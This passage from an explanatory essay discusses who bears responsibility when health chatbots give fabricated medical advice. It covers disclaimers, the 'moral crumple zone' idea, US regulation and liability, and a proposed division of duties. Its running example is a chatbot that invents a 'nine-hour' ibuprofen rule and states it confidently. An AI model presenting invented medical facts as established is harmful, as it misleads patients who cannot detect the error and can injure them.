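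These products do include some precautions. Copilot Health prioritises credible health organisations, chosen using principles published by the US National Academy of Medicine, and its answers link to their sources. Patients therefore get a mild form of source restriction without asking for it. Microsoft also invites users to give a thumbs down to any response that seems inaccurate. This will catch some errors but not convincing ones, because a patient who believes the nine-hour rule has no reason to report it.

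ChatGPT Health offers an option between typing a precaution every time and leaving prevention to the company. Users can save custom instructions that apply to all their Health chats, so a patient could enter a warning line once. She wouldn't have to remember it for each chat, but she would still have to know about it. The warning-line experiments didn't test saved instructions.

### Disclaimers in the answers

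Few patients are likely to study the terms of use, so a disclaimer in the answer itself might do more good. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) found in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* that such disclaimers had become rare. Between February and April 2025, they asked models released from 2022 onwards 500 common patient questions, three times each. They counted only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, so a suggestion to see a doctor did not count.

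GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2022, included a disclaimer in 26.3% of its answers. The average was 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for models from 2024 and 0.97% for models from 2025. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 included none. Across all models, disclaimers appeared in 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment but only 2.5% of answers about drug safety and interactions, the category that includes the ibuprofen question.

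The decline is clear for these text questions, but less so for medical images. Sharma and colleagues report that the share of image answers with disclaimers fell to 1.05% for the 2025 models. Their breakdown doesn't fit this figure, because Gemini 2.0 Flash still included disclaimers with 69% of chest X-rays and over a quarter of mammograms and skin images. A simple average of the four 2025 models is about 10%.

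They also tested the models through APIs, so they would have missed any notice that a company displays around the answer. Microsoft, for example, puts its standard disclaimer at the bottom of every Copilot Health communication, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft launches Copilot Health*. The models in the study are no longer current, and newer ones may behave differently.

Sharma and colleagues want disclaimers in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the question is. Adapting the disclaimers matters more than adding more of them. The same notice under every answer can't help a patient tell the nine-hour rule from the sound advice around it, and neither can a model that states 80% confidence every time. Such a general disclaimer may protect the company more than the patient. A specific warning would be much more useful, such as "I couldn't find a source for the nine-hour gap, so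 check it with a pharmacist."

### Blaming the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied high-profile accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage that followed. She argues that people may wrongly attribute responsibility to a human who had little control over what the system did, and she calls that human a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, a moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

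A patient fits this description in some ways. The woman didn't train the model, couldn't see its system prompt and had no way of knowing that the model had invented the rule. If the company answers her complaint by saying that she agreed to evaluate the output, she takes the blame for a failure that began elsewhere and put her in hospital.

But Elish's argument is about misplaced blame, and not all blame on users is misplaced. It depends on what the woman knew and could reasonably have done:

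- If the chatbot stated the rule flatly and she had no reason to doubt it, blaming her would be unfair, whatever the terms of use said.
- If the answer told her, right next to the rule, to check with a pharmacist first, and she could easily have done so, she shares some of the blame.
- If a pharmacist had already told her to avoid ibuprofen and she kept asking until the chatbot agreed with her, she deserves more of it.

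The company's share of the blame also depends on what it knew. No company can prevent every error, so one invented rule doesn't prove carelessness. Ignoring repeated reports of the same error, or failing to test an obvious precaution, would be much harder to excuse.

Groups representing US healthcare providers have made a similar case for doctors. In October 2026, they asked regulators to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of medical devices that use generative AI, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). These groups have an interest in avoiding liability, but if trained clinicians are not the right people to evaluate such tools, it is hard to see why patients should be.

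### What the law requires

In the United States, whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on its intended use, such as diagnosing or treating a disease, so the "not intended for diagnosis" labels have a legal purpose as well as a cautionary one. A label isn't always decisive, because regulators can also consider how a company designs and promotes a product. In 2024, Stanford HAI described chatbots as falling into a gap between health websites, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't regulate if they only report known medical information, and diagnostic software, which it evaluates carefully.

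The gap has not closed. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for views on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. Patients, healthcare providers and device companies sent hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). The discussion paper imposes no duties, and because it concerns devices, it may not affect chatbots that the law doesn't treat as devices.

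One of the paper's ideas is to rate a device by both how independently it acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports this approach but asks the FDA not to apply the word "device" to software outside the legal definition. The Chamber's members include AI model developers, who would benefit from a narrow definition.

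Rating chatbots by how independently they act could make them look safer than they are. A chatbot that only provides information acts less independently than a system that orders drugs, because a person decides what to do next. In a hospital, that person may be a doctor who spots a fabricated answer, but the woman with back pain is deciding at home and can't spot it herself.

Liability for injuries is also unsettled. *Microsoft Copilot Health*, a commentary by the American law firm Epstein Becker Green, notes that Microsoft uses disclaimers to present the product as informational and limit its liability, but that these disclaimers "may face real tests" in court. Several state medical boards are also examining whether AI health tools amount to practising medicine without a licence. If the woman brought a product liability claim, a court would first have to decide whether a chatbot's answer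 counts as a product. To win, she would generally have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury. Without a copy of the conversation, she may be unable to prove what the chatbot told her.

A court could also divide the loss. In many US states, an injured person who was partly at fault receives less compensation. If the woman's losses came to $10,000 and a jury found her 20% at fault, she would receive $8,000. This seems fairer than a contract that caps her claim at $100 however careful she was. But if companies had to pay for every harmful error, they might stop their chatbots from answering questions about medicines, which would hurt patients who have nobody else to ask.

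Consumer protection law offers another way to hold AI companies responsible. In October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The FTC reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, but its inquiry is not known to cover fabricated medical answers. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, links the inquiry to security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed. Several US states had already subpoenaed OpenAI about user safety in June, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*.

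The FTC's powers could still matter for health chatbots because they cover deceptive business practices. OpenAI promises "support that people can trust" in its announcement of ChatGPT Health, but tells users in its terms not to treat answers as a sole source of truth. The two statements may be compatible, but a regulator could reasonably ask which of them patients are likely to remember. An FTC case might change what companies promise or how they test their products, but it would not let the woman sue for her own injury.

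### Dividing the duties

A fair division would ask each party only for what it can know and do at a reasonable cost.

| Party | Fair to ask | Unfair or unrealistic to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Mention their medicines and conditions, and confirm advice before changing a treatment | Spot invented facts unaided, or check every claim |
| Chatbot providers | Build in precautions that pass testing, flag doubtful claims and publish error rates | Guarantee that no answer is ever wrong |
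| Doctors and pharmacists | Ask what the chatbot told the patient, without scolding | Correct conversations they never hear about |
| Regulators and public bodies | Require realistic tests and publish plain guidance | Check individual answers |

The patient's duty should grow with the stakes. Someone who asks what hypertension means can reasonably accept the answer without checking it. Someone about to combine two drugs should check the advice with a pharmacist or the leaflet in the box, as she should if it came from her sister. Checking takes no skill with prompts and protects her even if every other precaution fails, but it is harder for patients who lack easy access to a pharmacist or a leaflet.

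Providers should do the work that depends on knowing how the model behaves. If a precaution does well in testing, they could switch it on by default for health questions and let users turn it off. Users would keep most of the freedom that defenders of user choice care about, and frightened patients wouldn't have to find a setting. Rebitschek and colleagues worry that full automation would make patients less aware of their own decisions, so the chatbot should mark doubtful claims in its answer instead of silently removing them.

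Doctors and pharmacists can catch some of the remaining fabrications, but only if patients mention them. In the rare disease survey, most respondents had never discussed AI-generated information with a health professional. Asking a patient "Have you looked this up with a chatbot, and what did it tell you?" takes a few seconds and might have brought the nine-hour rule to light.
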